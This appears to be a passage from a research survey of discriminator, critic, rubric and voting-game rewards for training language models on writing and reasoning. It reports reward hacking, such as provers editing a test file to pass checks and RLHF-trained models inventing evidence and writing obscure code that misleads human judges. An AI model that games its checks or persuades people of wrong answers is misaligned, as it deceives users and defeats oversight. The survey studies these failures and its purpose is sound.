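Let $\rho$ be the distribution of human answers to a prompt $x$, and $\pi$ the distribution of the prover's answers. The discriminator reads an answer $y$ and estimates the probability $D(x,y)$ that a human wrote it. The two players' goals are

$$\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log(1 - D(x,y))\big], \qquad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

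Suppose the prover writes four stories for a prompt, and the discriminator gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which are the rewards. Their average is 0.3, so the update pushes the first story up by 0.2, leaves the second alone and pushes the other two down by 0.1 each.

The discriminator trains on the human story for a prompt and one of the prover's stories for the same prompt. If it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 of being human-written, its loss is $-\log 0.6 - \log(1 - 0.5) = 1.20$. The update raises the probability for the human story and lowers it for the prover's. At 0.8 and 0.3, the loss would be 0.58. Both players then repeat the process with new prompts and stories.

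### When the only difference is length

For a given prover, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}$$

Quality does not appear in this formula. It depends only on how often humans and the prover write each answer.

Suppose people write short stories 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time, while the prover does the reverse. All the stories are equally good.

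| Prover's share of short stories | Reward for a short story | Reward for a long story |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 |

At first, the prover gets a higher reward for short stories, so all it learns is to write more of them. Once its proportions match the human ones, every story gets a reward of 0.5 and learning stops. If it writes only short stories, a long one becomes a sign of human authorship and gets a higher reward.

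This correction requires the discriminator to keep learning. A discriminator frozen at the first row would keep giving short stories a reward of 0.80, and the prover would stop writing long ones. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, saw a similar failure when they trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers. With a frozen discriminator, the model's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, whereas training remained stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

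### Adding a pass-or-fail check

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator alongside another reward. Their starting point is that an answer can pass a check and still be unwelcome. A program that rewrites someone's code from scratch may pass every test, for example, but the programmer probably wanted a small repair. Their reward is

$$R = c \cdot D(x, y)$$

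where $c$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. They tested this on three tasks.

| Task | Starting model | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22,000 human fixes | Software tests |
| Writing stories | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25,000 highly rated Reddit stories | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite prefers the story to the human one |
| Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15,000 solutions by the model o4-mini | A test file that the prover can edit |

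They compared the method with training on the check alone, training on the discriminator alone, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the examples token by token.

In bug fixing, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the model's edits were close in size to those of human programmers. Training on the check alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite an instruction in its prompt not to. Fine-tuning and training on the discriminator alone each produced small edits but improved accuracy little or not at all. Damani and colleagues suggest that an example shows the size of an edit clearly but its correctness only implicitly.

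For stories, GPT-5.5 compared the prover's work with the human story for the same prompt. The combined reward raised the prover's win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on this check alone raised it slightly more but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other method. Damani and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. Stories from the combined reward were more varied and closer to the human mix. A stronger penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model did not have the same effect.

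Another model judged these stories, with no human judges, and the human-written story still won nearly four out of five comparisons. So the experiment is good evidence that a discriminator can limit over-optimisation of a model judge, but it doesn't show that a discriminator can replace the judge.

The clearest result came from Countdown-Code, where the prover has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target but can also cheat by changing the test file. Provers that were fine-tuned and then trained on the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time. With the combined reward, the rate was 1%, and accuracy on the real puzzle rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating began to spread around step 30 but quickly fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it as the prover's work.

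Because the two rewards are multiplied, a cheating answer earns 0 if the discriminator is certain that it came from the prover. Adding the rewards would give that answer 1, which is more than an honest failure with a discriminator score of 0.5 would earn. In the experiments, adding worked about as well as multiplying for bug fixing but much worse for Countdown-Code.

The product does not put correctness strictly first, though. Against the best possible discriminator, the average reward is the pass rate multiplied by

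$$\sum_y \frac{\rho(y)\,\pi(y)}{\rho(y) + \pi(y)}$$

where $\pi$ now covers only the answers that pass. This sum is 0.5 when the prover matches the human distribution, and 0.32 when its proportions of short and long stories are reversed as above. A prover that passes 40% of the time with human proportions would therefore earn 0.20, and one that passes 60% of the time with reversed proportions would earn 0.19. The prover can gain by giving up some correctness to look more human.

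### Learning from expert answers alone

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both prover and critic, with no separate check on the answers. As the prover, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it reads the expert's answer and the prover's answer without being told which is which, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.

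The critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0 for picking the prover's, and the prover receives the reverse. In the mathematical tasks, the critic can also declare a tie, which gives it 0.55 and the prover 0.6. The critic should therefore declare a tie unless it has more than a 55% chance of picking the expert's answer. Without this option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the prover's reward would be random.

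The researchers tested the method on Countdown (making 24 from four numbers), DeepMath (a collection of harder mathematics problems) and poetry. For poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

| Training | Countdown accuracy | DeepMath accuracy | Poetry win rate |
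|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Prover and critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifiable reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion. On both mathematical tasks, training with the critic gave much of the benefit of training with an answer key, though it scored nearly nine points lower on DeepMath. On poetry, it did much better than fine-tuning, but GPT-5 still preferred the original poem three times out of four.

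The mathematical results are limited evidence about poetry, because a poem can differ from the human-written original in many ways without being worse. A typical DeepMath problem has one correct answer, so a prover that gives the same answer as the expert is right. If the two answers differ, the critic can work out which one is wrong.

Another result in the paper suggests that the critic learned less about poetry than about mathematics. The researchers had the 7-billion-parameter prover write 16 answers, and the trained critic picked one through a knockout tournament. This raised DeepMath accuracy to 68.4%, but the poetry win rate, which is how often GPT-5 preferred the prover's poems to the originals, stayed at 25.0%.

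### Keeping the training stable

In its checkability training, OpenAI kept old solutions in the verifier's data so that earlier tricks would not work again. Cai and colleagues ran into this problem, with their prover cycling through a fixed set of tricks. They similarly drew half of the critic's comparisons from a store of all the prover's past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward swung wildly after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually declared a tie every time.

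They removed each part of the method in turn and measured DeepMath accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for prover and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% |

Even with all these measures, the rewards and the validation score oscillated during poetry training. The researchers don't know how much of the oscillation is harmful and how much reflects the many acceptable ways to write a poem.

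Damani and colleagues also keep past answers and train the discriminator for 20 steps before the prover starts. They pause its updates whenever it identifies at least 80% of the latest answers correctly, because a discriminator that is nearly always right gives every answer a reward close to zero. They say these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) explains why past answers help. When a discriminator learns from pairs, its ideal score is $\log(\rho/\pi)$ plus a constant. With the proportions in the length example, a short story scores 2.77 higher than a long one. If half of the discriminator's data comes from earlier provers that wrote equal numbers of each, the gap falls to 2.01. The discriminator still prefers short stories, but its preference reacts less to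 the latest change in the prover. In the paper's experiments, replacing half of each batch with past comparisons raised win rates by 1 to 2 percentage points without extra discriminator training.

### Surface clues

If a discriminator can tell model text from human text by word count, it doesn't need to learn to recognize good writing. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the prover's stories swung up and down. They solved this by having Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite describe each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and giving the discriminator only the description.

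The description also brings in some judgement of quality from another model, because the instructions ask Gemini to identify plot holes and say whether the story is original or clichéd. The human examples still determine how the discriminator uses that judgement. If most of the human stories had plot holes, the prover would earn reward for including them.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts its discriminator to eight named features, including length and helpfulness. Length was still a shortcut, but retraining the discriminator on recent answers kept the prover's answers much closer in length to the human examples than freezing it did.

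Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, reply more optimistically that once the prover matches the examples in length and formatting, those clues no longer help the discriminator, which must find deeper differences. To test this, they trained models on three tasks with known answers but hid the answer checker from both players. The discriminator was a separate model, so they could vary its size.

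| Task | Verifiable reward | Smaller discriminator | Larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Countdown-Code | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Finding a molecule's chemical formula | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

The larger discriminators had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other tasks. They learned more than surface features, since a wrong product looks much like a right one. However, the researchers trained these versions for longer than the ones with a verifiable reward, and the differences on the first two tasks are within the margin of error. Simple fine-tuning did best on the chemistry task, with 94.5%. These answers are also short and leave little room for style, so surface clues are less of a problem than they would be in a story.

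### Resembling good work and being good

In a harder test, Bou and colleagues gave a model the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and asked for a plausible abstract. They trained a 32-billion-parameter prover against a 235-billion-parameter discriminator. Evaluators who held or were pursuing a biomedical PhD then read a real abstract and a generated one, and tried to pick out which was generated.

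They were wrong 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. For abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, they were wrong 21% to 37% of the time. Five language models did better, picking the wrong abstract about 35% of the time after training.

But the evaluators were also wrong 44% of the time about abstracts the prover wrote before training, so it was already harder to identify than the three newer commercial models. That is poor evidence that it wrote better science. Bou and colleagues also noticed that the trained prover's abstracts described preliminary findings and built hypotheses on them. The prover had seen only a title, so it must have invented these findings. Real abstracts often report preliminary results, and the discriminator could not check whether the prover's were real.

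Research on creative writing points to the same gap. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found no evidence that people judged passages less creative when a leading AI-text detector rated them more AI-like. Scores from a reward model trained on experts' edits of AI text did predict people's judgements. The detector rated every AI passage 100% AI-like, so its scores could only distinguish among the human passages, and it had not been trained against a prover. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using "sounds human" as a measure of quality.

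Imitation can nevertheless be a better target than a quality score. Wiliński and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on example answers, which gave it a 79.0% win rate against the original model. Further training to maximise scores for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the win rate to 73.8%. Training the fine-tuned model instead to match the examples on features that included those same scores raised it to 85.8%. The model could learn from the examples how much of each quality an answer should have, which it could not learn from a reward that always rises with the score. Despite the paper's title, the examples came from GPT-5.1 rather than people, and a model judged the answers. Without the initial fine-tuning, the two methods did equally well.

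### Can the prover surpass its examples?

If the discriminator is the only source of reward, a prover that matches the human examples perfectly cannot increase its reward any further. Writing better stories than the humans would make its text easier to identify and reduce its reward.

Ye and colleagues report a possible exception. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.1 on a set of chat prompts, slightly above the 51.7 of GPT-5-Chat, whose answers it had learned to imitate, and it was also ahead on three other sets. This is weak evidence that a student can overtake its teacher. The student had already scored 50.0 before this training, so the measure hardly separates the two models, and the researchers chose the version of the student with the highest score.

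Countdown-Code is a better example. About 10% of the sample solutions that Damani and colleagues used were cheats, but the trained prover cheated only 1% of the time. Exact imitation would have kept the rate near 10%, and the experiment doesn't show why the prover cheated less.

They generally address the problem with the separate check, which can reward a correct solution even if few of the examples are correct. For fiction, the check is whether a judge prefers the prover's story to a human one, so it rewards stories that surpass the examples, at least as the judge rates them. The designer can also raise the standard by choosing better examples, as Damani and colleagues did when they kept only stories with high Reddit scores.

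The story writer's win rate was 22% and the poet's was 25%, so neither came close to beating the human work it learned from. The quality of the examples therefore probably wasn't what limited these provers. Both were small models, and a stronger prover would better test whether human examples limit what a prover can learn.

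## Creative writing: critics, rubrics and hidden-information games

A discriminator only has to decide who wrote a story, not whether it is good. Other schemes for fiction need something closer to literary judgement, so their success depends partly on how well a model can judge a story.

### How well models judge stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Judges saw two stories written for the same prompt and predicted which had more upvotes. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and the training set has another 43,827 from earlier years.

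Raw upvotes are a poor guide to quality. Older stories have had more time to collect them, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the newer story was more popular by a clear margin. In about 65% of these pairs, the more popular story was also longer, so a judge could have scored about 65% by always picking the longer story. The researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular.

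| Judge | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the pairs (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| The best trained judge that writes out its reasons first | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

A small model trained on readers' choices was a better judge than much larger models that were only prompted. Training a judge to write an explanation before choosing lowered its accuracy, although explanations often help judges in mathematics. All the prompted judges are now old, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

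The 78% measures agreement with the taste of one online community. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke, while many of the losers felt dry. They also note that upvotes can reflect the time of posting or the author's reputation.

A verifier used as a reward has to judge the prover's stories, and here the reward model did much worse. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. The 46 crowd workers who compared these pairs preferred the story ranked best only 56.4% of the time, which is little better than guessing for stories from opposite ends of the ranking. The reward model also did poorly on five outside tests that consist largely of model-written text, scoring between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

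### What this means for a reward

Motwani and colleagues show how a judge's accuracy limits what a prover can learn from it. When the judge picks one of two stories by the prover, the expected gain in quality over a single story is

$$\text{Gap} = \mu\,\nu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two of the prover's stories, and $\nu$ is how far the judge's chance of picking the better one exceeds 50%, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If a story's reward is the share of other stories it beats, a small training update raises average quality in proportion to this gap.

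A judge that is right 78% of the time has a $\nu$ of about 0.28, compared with about 0.064 for one that is right 56.4% of the time. The prover would learn less than a quarter as fast from the second judge. This comparison probably understates the reward model's quality, because readers disagree and even a perfect judge could not match all of them. In a human test by Motwani and colleagues, any two annotators agreed on 77% to 85% of pairs.

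Both factors can also shrink during training. If the prover's stories all become alike, $\mu$ falls to zero and learning stops. If the prover finds a style that the judge wrongly prefers, $\nu$ becomes negative and each update makes the stories worse. Retraining the judge could restore $\nu$, but the prover's new stories have no Reddit upvotes to train it on.

### A critic that helps the prover revise

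A critic can help without ever giving a score. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, train a critic to write advice that a particular prover can use. The prover and the critic both start as Qwen3-8B, and a third model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, acts as a frozen judge. The critic trains as follows:

1. The prover writes a first draft.
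2. The critic reads the prompt and the draft, and writes four separate critiques.
3. The prover revises the same draft four times, following a different critique each time.
4. The judge reads the prompt, the draft, one critique and the resulting revision, and gives the critique a score from 1 to 10.

Before giving this score, the judge rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the prover followed it, whether the weakness improved, and whether the revision still fits the prompt. The critic's update compares the four scores by subtracting their average from each and dividing by their standard deviation. If the scores are 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the update weights the first critique by +1.63, the second by 0, and the other two by −0.82 each.

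Simpler rewards can give credit for the wrong thing. Suppose the critic's only advice is "make it more vivid", and the prover happens to fix a confusing ending while rewriting the story. A reward for better revisions would credit the useless advice. A reward for good-looking critiques would credit an expert analysis that the prover can't act on. In a preliminary experiment, Kim and colleagues found that the judge rated larger critics' critiques higher, but that these critiques improved the same prover's revisions little more than smaller critics' did.

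The prover then learns from its own revisions. A judge that doesn't see the critique compares each revision with its draft, and the researchers keep the pairs in which the judge prefers the revision. They use these pairs for direct preference optimization, as RLAC does, so the prover learns to write on its first attempt what it previously wrote only after criticism. The critic and the prover take turns training for three rounds.

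#### Cooperation and its limits

RLAC's critic earns reward by exposing an error, but this critic earns it only if the prover corrects the weakness, so the two have no conflicting interests. This rewards the critic for ignoring a serious flaw that the prover can't fix and naming a smaller one that the prover can. Its feedback is therefore more useful for training the prover, but less reliable as a measure of whether a story is good.

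The frozen judge is the only check on both models, and they could learn to exploit it together. If the judge overrates sensory detail, the critic can ask for more of it, the prover can easily supply it, and training will reward both. Kim and colleagues checked whether the scores were peculiar to one judge by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the revisions. It picked the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of prompts. However, two judges can share a bias, and the check doesn't show what happens after much longer training.

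#### Results against frozen critics

The table shows the prover's scores after training on revisions guided by different critics. The second column shows the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it on the part of the HelloBench benchmark that tests creative, long-form text.

| Critic | WritingBench | HelloBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained prover) | 72.3 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, frozen | 75.4 | 50.9 |
| 8B, rewarded for better revisions | 75.6 | 45.1 |
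| 8B, rewarded for good-looking critiques | 75.2 | 49.8 |
| 8B, full reward, trained once | 76.0 | 53.8 |
| 8B, full reward, retrained each round | 76.7 | 54.6 |

The frozen critic provides about 70% of the total gain on WritingBench. Training a much smaller critic for this prover adds 0.6 points, and retraining it in each round adds another 0.8. On HelloBench, the gain from retraining is well within the variation between repeated tests.

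The two provers also differed in how their training pairs were collected. The prover with the retrained critic learned from three batches of 2,000 pairs and wrote each new batch after its previous update, while the prover with the critic trained once learned from 6,000 pairs in a single stage. Fresh drafts might have helped even if the critic had stayed the same.

The content of the critiques mattered. Before the prover was trained, revising a draft with the trained critic's advice raised its WritingBench score by 2.8 points. Revising without advice raised it by 1.0, and revising with advice meant for a different draft raised it by 0.6.

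Three university students also compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. On 36 prompts, the majority preferred the prover with the retrained critic, and on 5 they preferred the prover whose critic was trained only once. This is stronger support for retraining than the difference in scores, and it doesn't depend on a model judge. But according to Fein and colleagues, WritingBench covers a broad range of professional and functional writing, so the students were not mainly judging fiction. The main results also don't separate better writing from longer writing, and they include no measure of variety.

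### Adding criteria one at a time

A rubric makes a model's judgement more specific. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to supply rewards in medicine and science. A fixed rubric can still be exploited. In the same two fields, Scale Labs found that training against weak judges led to large gains that better judges didn't confirm. For example, the weak judges gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. Stronger judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

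The fiction-writing model that Motwani and colleagues trained with a fixed rubric stopped improving early. Their alternative, Rubric Curriculum RL, has the judge compare stories in pairs instead of scoring them individually. The judge, a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-4B, also starts with one criterion and gets another every 100 training steps until it has 13. The first criterion is whether the story follows the prompt, followed by plot, character, tension and eventually originality.

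The prover writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares every pair on each criterion in use. A story's reward is

$$R_i = \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\, R_i^{(m)}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria so far and $R_i^{(m)}$ is the share of the other seven stories that story $i$ beats on criterion $m$. The newest criterion has a weight $w_m$ of 1/2, and the older ones share the other half equally.

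Suppose a story beats five of the others on following the prompt, four on plot and two on character. At step 150, only the first two criteria count, so its reward is 0.64. The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The story is above that average, so the update makes it more likely. By step 250, character makes up half the reward. The story's reward falls to 0.46, and the update makes it slightly less likely.

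This also reduces the value of a trick that works on only one criterion. If the prover learns to fool the judge about plot, that criterion counts for half the reward while it is new, a quarter after the next one arrives, and 1/24 once all 13 are in use. But a trick that makes a story look better on every criterion, such as a solemn tone, keeps its full value. The method is not a verifier game, because the schedule is fixed in advance and the judge is never trained on its mistakes.

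Motwani and colleagues settled on 100 steps after training provers, each on a single criterion. The provers kept getting better at their criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

#### The 70.5% result

Three professional annotators with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the untrained original. They didn't know which model wrote which story, and the order was random. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Its advantage was larger for interest and originality (66.1%) than for coherence (61.5%).

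The annotators were independent of the training judge, and the researchers found no sign that the trained model's longer stories won more often than its shorter ones. The annotators' judgments are therefore good evidence that the stories improved. They don't show that changing the criteria caused the improvement, because the annotators never compared the method with a fixed rubric.

GPT-5.2 compared each version with the untrained model on two fiction benchmarks, and the table shows how often it preferred each version. GPT-5.2 had no part in the training, but its instructions named some of the same qualities as the training rubric.

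| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, individual scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Changing criteria, individual scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Changing criteria, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain comes from comparing stories in pairs. Changing the criteria adds four points on one benchmark and one point on the other, but it gives no reliable gain without pairwise comparisons. When the researchers tried three random orders for the criteria, the win rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% on FictionBench and from 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing v3, so the small advantage of changing the criteria could be chance.

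The result also depends on the judge. On Creative Writing v3, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus chose them 59.2% of the time. When Claude scored the stories individually, it gave the trained model's stories slightly lower scores than the original model's.

There is better evidence that changing the criteria preserves variety. The researchers measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probabilities over many possible next words. Entropy fell by 7% with the full method, by 27% with a fixed rubric and individual scores, and by 17% within 300 steps with pairwise comparisons and a fixed rubric. The full method also produced less repeated phrasing than the untrained model. However, entropy measures word choice, and a model can vary its wording while repeating the same story.

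Changing the criteria helped more with health questions. The method improved the model's score on them by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for a version with individual scores and 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to score individually than literary ones.

### Finding the player with the hidden prompt

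These methods all rely on a frozen judge of quality. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, try to avoid one by asking a question whose answer is already stored in the training program. Their method, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy? Several copies of a model write from the same material, except that the program hides part of it from one copy, the spy. All the copies then read the results and vote on who the spy is.

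This example round has four players, though the paper uses five. Suppose the prompt is "A lighthouse keeper finds a letter dated tomorrow". Players A, B and C see all of it, and D sees only "A lighthouse keeper finds". A and C write stories that depend on the date. B mentions the letter but does little with it. D guesses the rest and writes about a keeper who finds a shipwrecked sailor. A, B and C then vote for D, and D votes for B.

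Each player gets a reward for voting and a reward for writing. The voting reward is 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise, so A, B and C earn 1 and D earns 0. The writing rewards depend on the number of votes that each player receives:

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_{\text{spy}} - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{n}\,(m_{\text{spy}} - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

where $m$ is a player's number of votes, $\bar m$ is the average for the $n$ ordinary players, and $j$ is one of them. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of the contest with the spy and of the contest among the ordinary players. With both set to 1, the rewards are:

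| Player | Votes received | Writing reward | Minus the usual reward for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.22 | 0.56 |
| B | 1 | 0.22 | −0.44 |
| C | 0 | 1.22 | 0.56 |
| D (spy) | 3 | −2.67 | −0.67 |

The writing rewards always add up to zero. The last column assumes that spies have recently averaged −2 and ordinary players 0.67. Subtracting these averages matters because the spy has a harder task and would otherwise get a negative signal even for writing well. With this correction, the model averaged 50.4% on a set of mathematics and general reasoning tests. Without it, the average was 37.5%, which is worse than before training.

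The model trains in one role at a time, switching from voting to writing once about 90% of the votes are correct, and back to voting when 40% are wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained both roles together, accuracy on the mathematics tests fell below that of the untrained model.

### Do votes track literary quality?

The program can check each vote against the spy's actual identity, so the voting reward is verifiable. The writing reward depends on the votes themselves, which makes it "non-verifiable", the term used in a comment in the paper's pseudocode.

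The weakest part of the game is the contest among the ordinary players. A vote for A, B or C is always wrong and earns 0, no matter which of them wrote the worst story, so voters never learn which ordinary player deserves suspicion. Yet their mistaken votes determine which of these players' stories the update reinforces.

Voters who learn to find missing information might also reward the wrong qualities. A subtle story that only hints at the date on the letter could look like the spy's work, while a dull one that repeats every detail of the prompt would avoid suspicion. According to the voting instructions, ordinary players tend to converge on the same theme, so voters could penalize an unusual interpretation.

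In practice, the votes reflect quality to some extent, partly because voters are instructed to look for shallow stories, weak narrative craft and low creativity as well as departures from the prompt. The voters therefore act partly as ordinary model judges with a rubric.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the spy sees. The main text says the program hides 20% of the prompt from the spy, but the printed instructions say the spy sees none of it. If the spy sees no prompt, finding the spy mostly tests whether a story is on topic.

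Wang and colleagues tested the link between votes and story quality by having GPT-4o rank the five stories in each of 100 games. Stories with more votes had worse average ranks. But the spy's missing information probably attracts votes and also makes its story worse, which could produce this pattern even if the votes among ordinary players were random. A better test would have left out the spies' stories and asked people to rank the rest.

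### Results of the voting game

The trained models nevertheless did well. Ten PhD students ranked stories by four versions of Qwen3-4B without knowing which was which. They placed SpyRL's story above the untrained model's for 80% of prompts from WritingPrompts and 85% from WritingBench. GPT-4o, which had no part in SpyRL's training, gave similar results (81% and 75%), as did Gemini 3.5 Flash (82% and 81%). The students also preferred SpyRL's stories for novelty, so the game doesn't seem to have made the stories noticeably conventional.

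Only one student judged the stories for each prompt, so we can't tell how much the students would have agreed with each other. The training instructions asked for 300 to 500 words, but the comparisons don't adjust for length. They also cover one story at a time, so they can't reveal whether a plot that seems novel once is the model's answer to every prompt.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed closely with the students. When GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's story overall, a student did too in 91% of cases, and when a student preferred SpyRL's story, GPT-4o did too in 94% of cases. Both figures are high partly because the students preferred SpyRL's stories about 80% of the time. A judge that always chose SpyRL would have scored about 80% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

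The most useful comparison is with models trained against a model judge and a rubric. On WritingPrompts, GPT-4o rated SpyRL's stories better 59% of the time when the rival's training judge was Qwen3.5-27B, and 49% when it was GPT-4o. The 49% is a good result for SpyRL because that rival was trained against the same model that picked the winner. SpyRL also avoided the cost of an outside judge, about $900 for GPT-4o. However, the rivals trained for only 50 iterations, half of SpyRL's usual number.

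Only the mathematics experiments tested the game with parts removed, so it is unclear how much the game itself improves fiction. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 68.2% to 79.5% with the full game, but only to 72.3% with frozen voters and 71.6% without hidden information. Problems with definite answers may give voters much clearer evidence than stories do.

Training only the voters raised accuracy by just one point. Zhang, Ding and colleagues had more success with a related idea in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025). They took pairs of answers from existing preference data and rewarded a model for picking the preferred one. With this reward alone, the model's own answers became very short, so the team had to add a small amount of training against an ordinary reward model. The combined method beat training against the reward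 model alone by an average of 3.3 points on seven open-ended benchmarks.

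## What the prover may learn besides being right

In most of these schemes, the prover gets more reward when the verifier accepts its answer. Training therefore reinforces whatever wins acceptance, whether or not the answer is right. The prover might learn to persuade, or to work out what its grader tends to accept and supply that. It might also keep making an error that the verifier never detects, because nothing in the game discourages it.

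### Persuading people of wrong answers

The best-known evidence on persuasion comes from ordinary RLHF, with no verifier that keeps learning. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

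The rewards imitated human approval. For the questions, the researchers used a reward model trained on either people's judgements of similar arguments or general preferences between chatbot answers. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average, and a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest. A pilot study had shown that people judging a program usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

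The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with more money for correct judgements. The judges had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
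|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but they got better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage, and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set.

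The programming result follows partly from the reward, since a model trained on simple tests learns to pass simple tests. Three minutes is also too short to read a long passage properly, and the models are now old. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the models had misled people because their reward imitated human approval.

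More recent models can be harder to persuade. Claude Haiku 4.5 was harder to persuade in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, but the deceptive prover there had not been trained to deceive, and the judge was not a person.

A verifier game reduces how much a prover gains from being persuasive. Suppose a prover is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of plainly written wrong ones and 60% of persuasive wrong ones. Writing persuasively raises the prover's overall acceptance rate from 54% to 72%. To gain as much by solving more problems, it would have to be right 70% of the time. If the verifier is then retrained on the persuasive wrong answers and accepts only 35% of them, persuasion raises the overall rate from 54% to only 57%, which the prover could match by being right 45% of the time.

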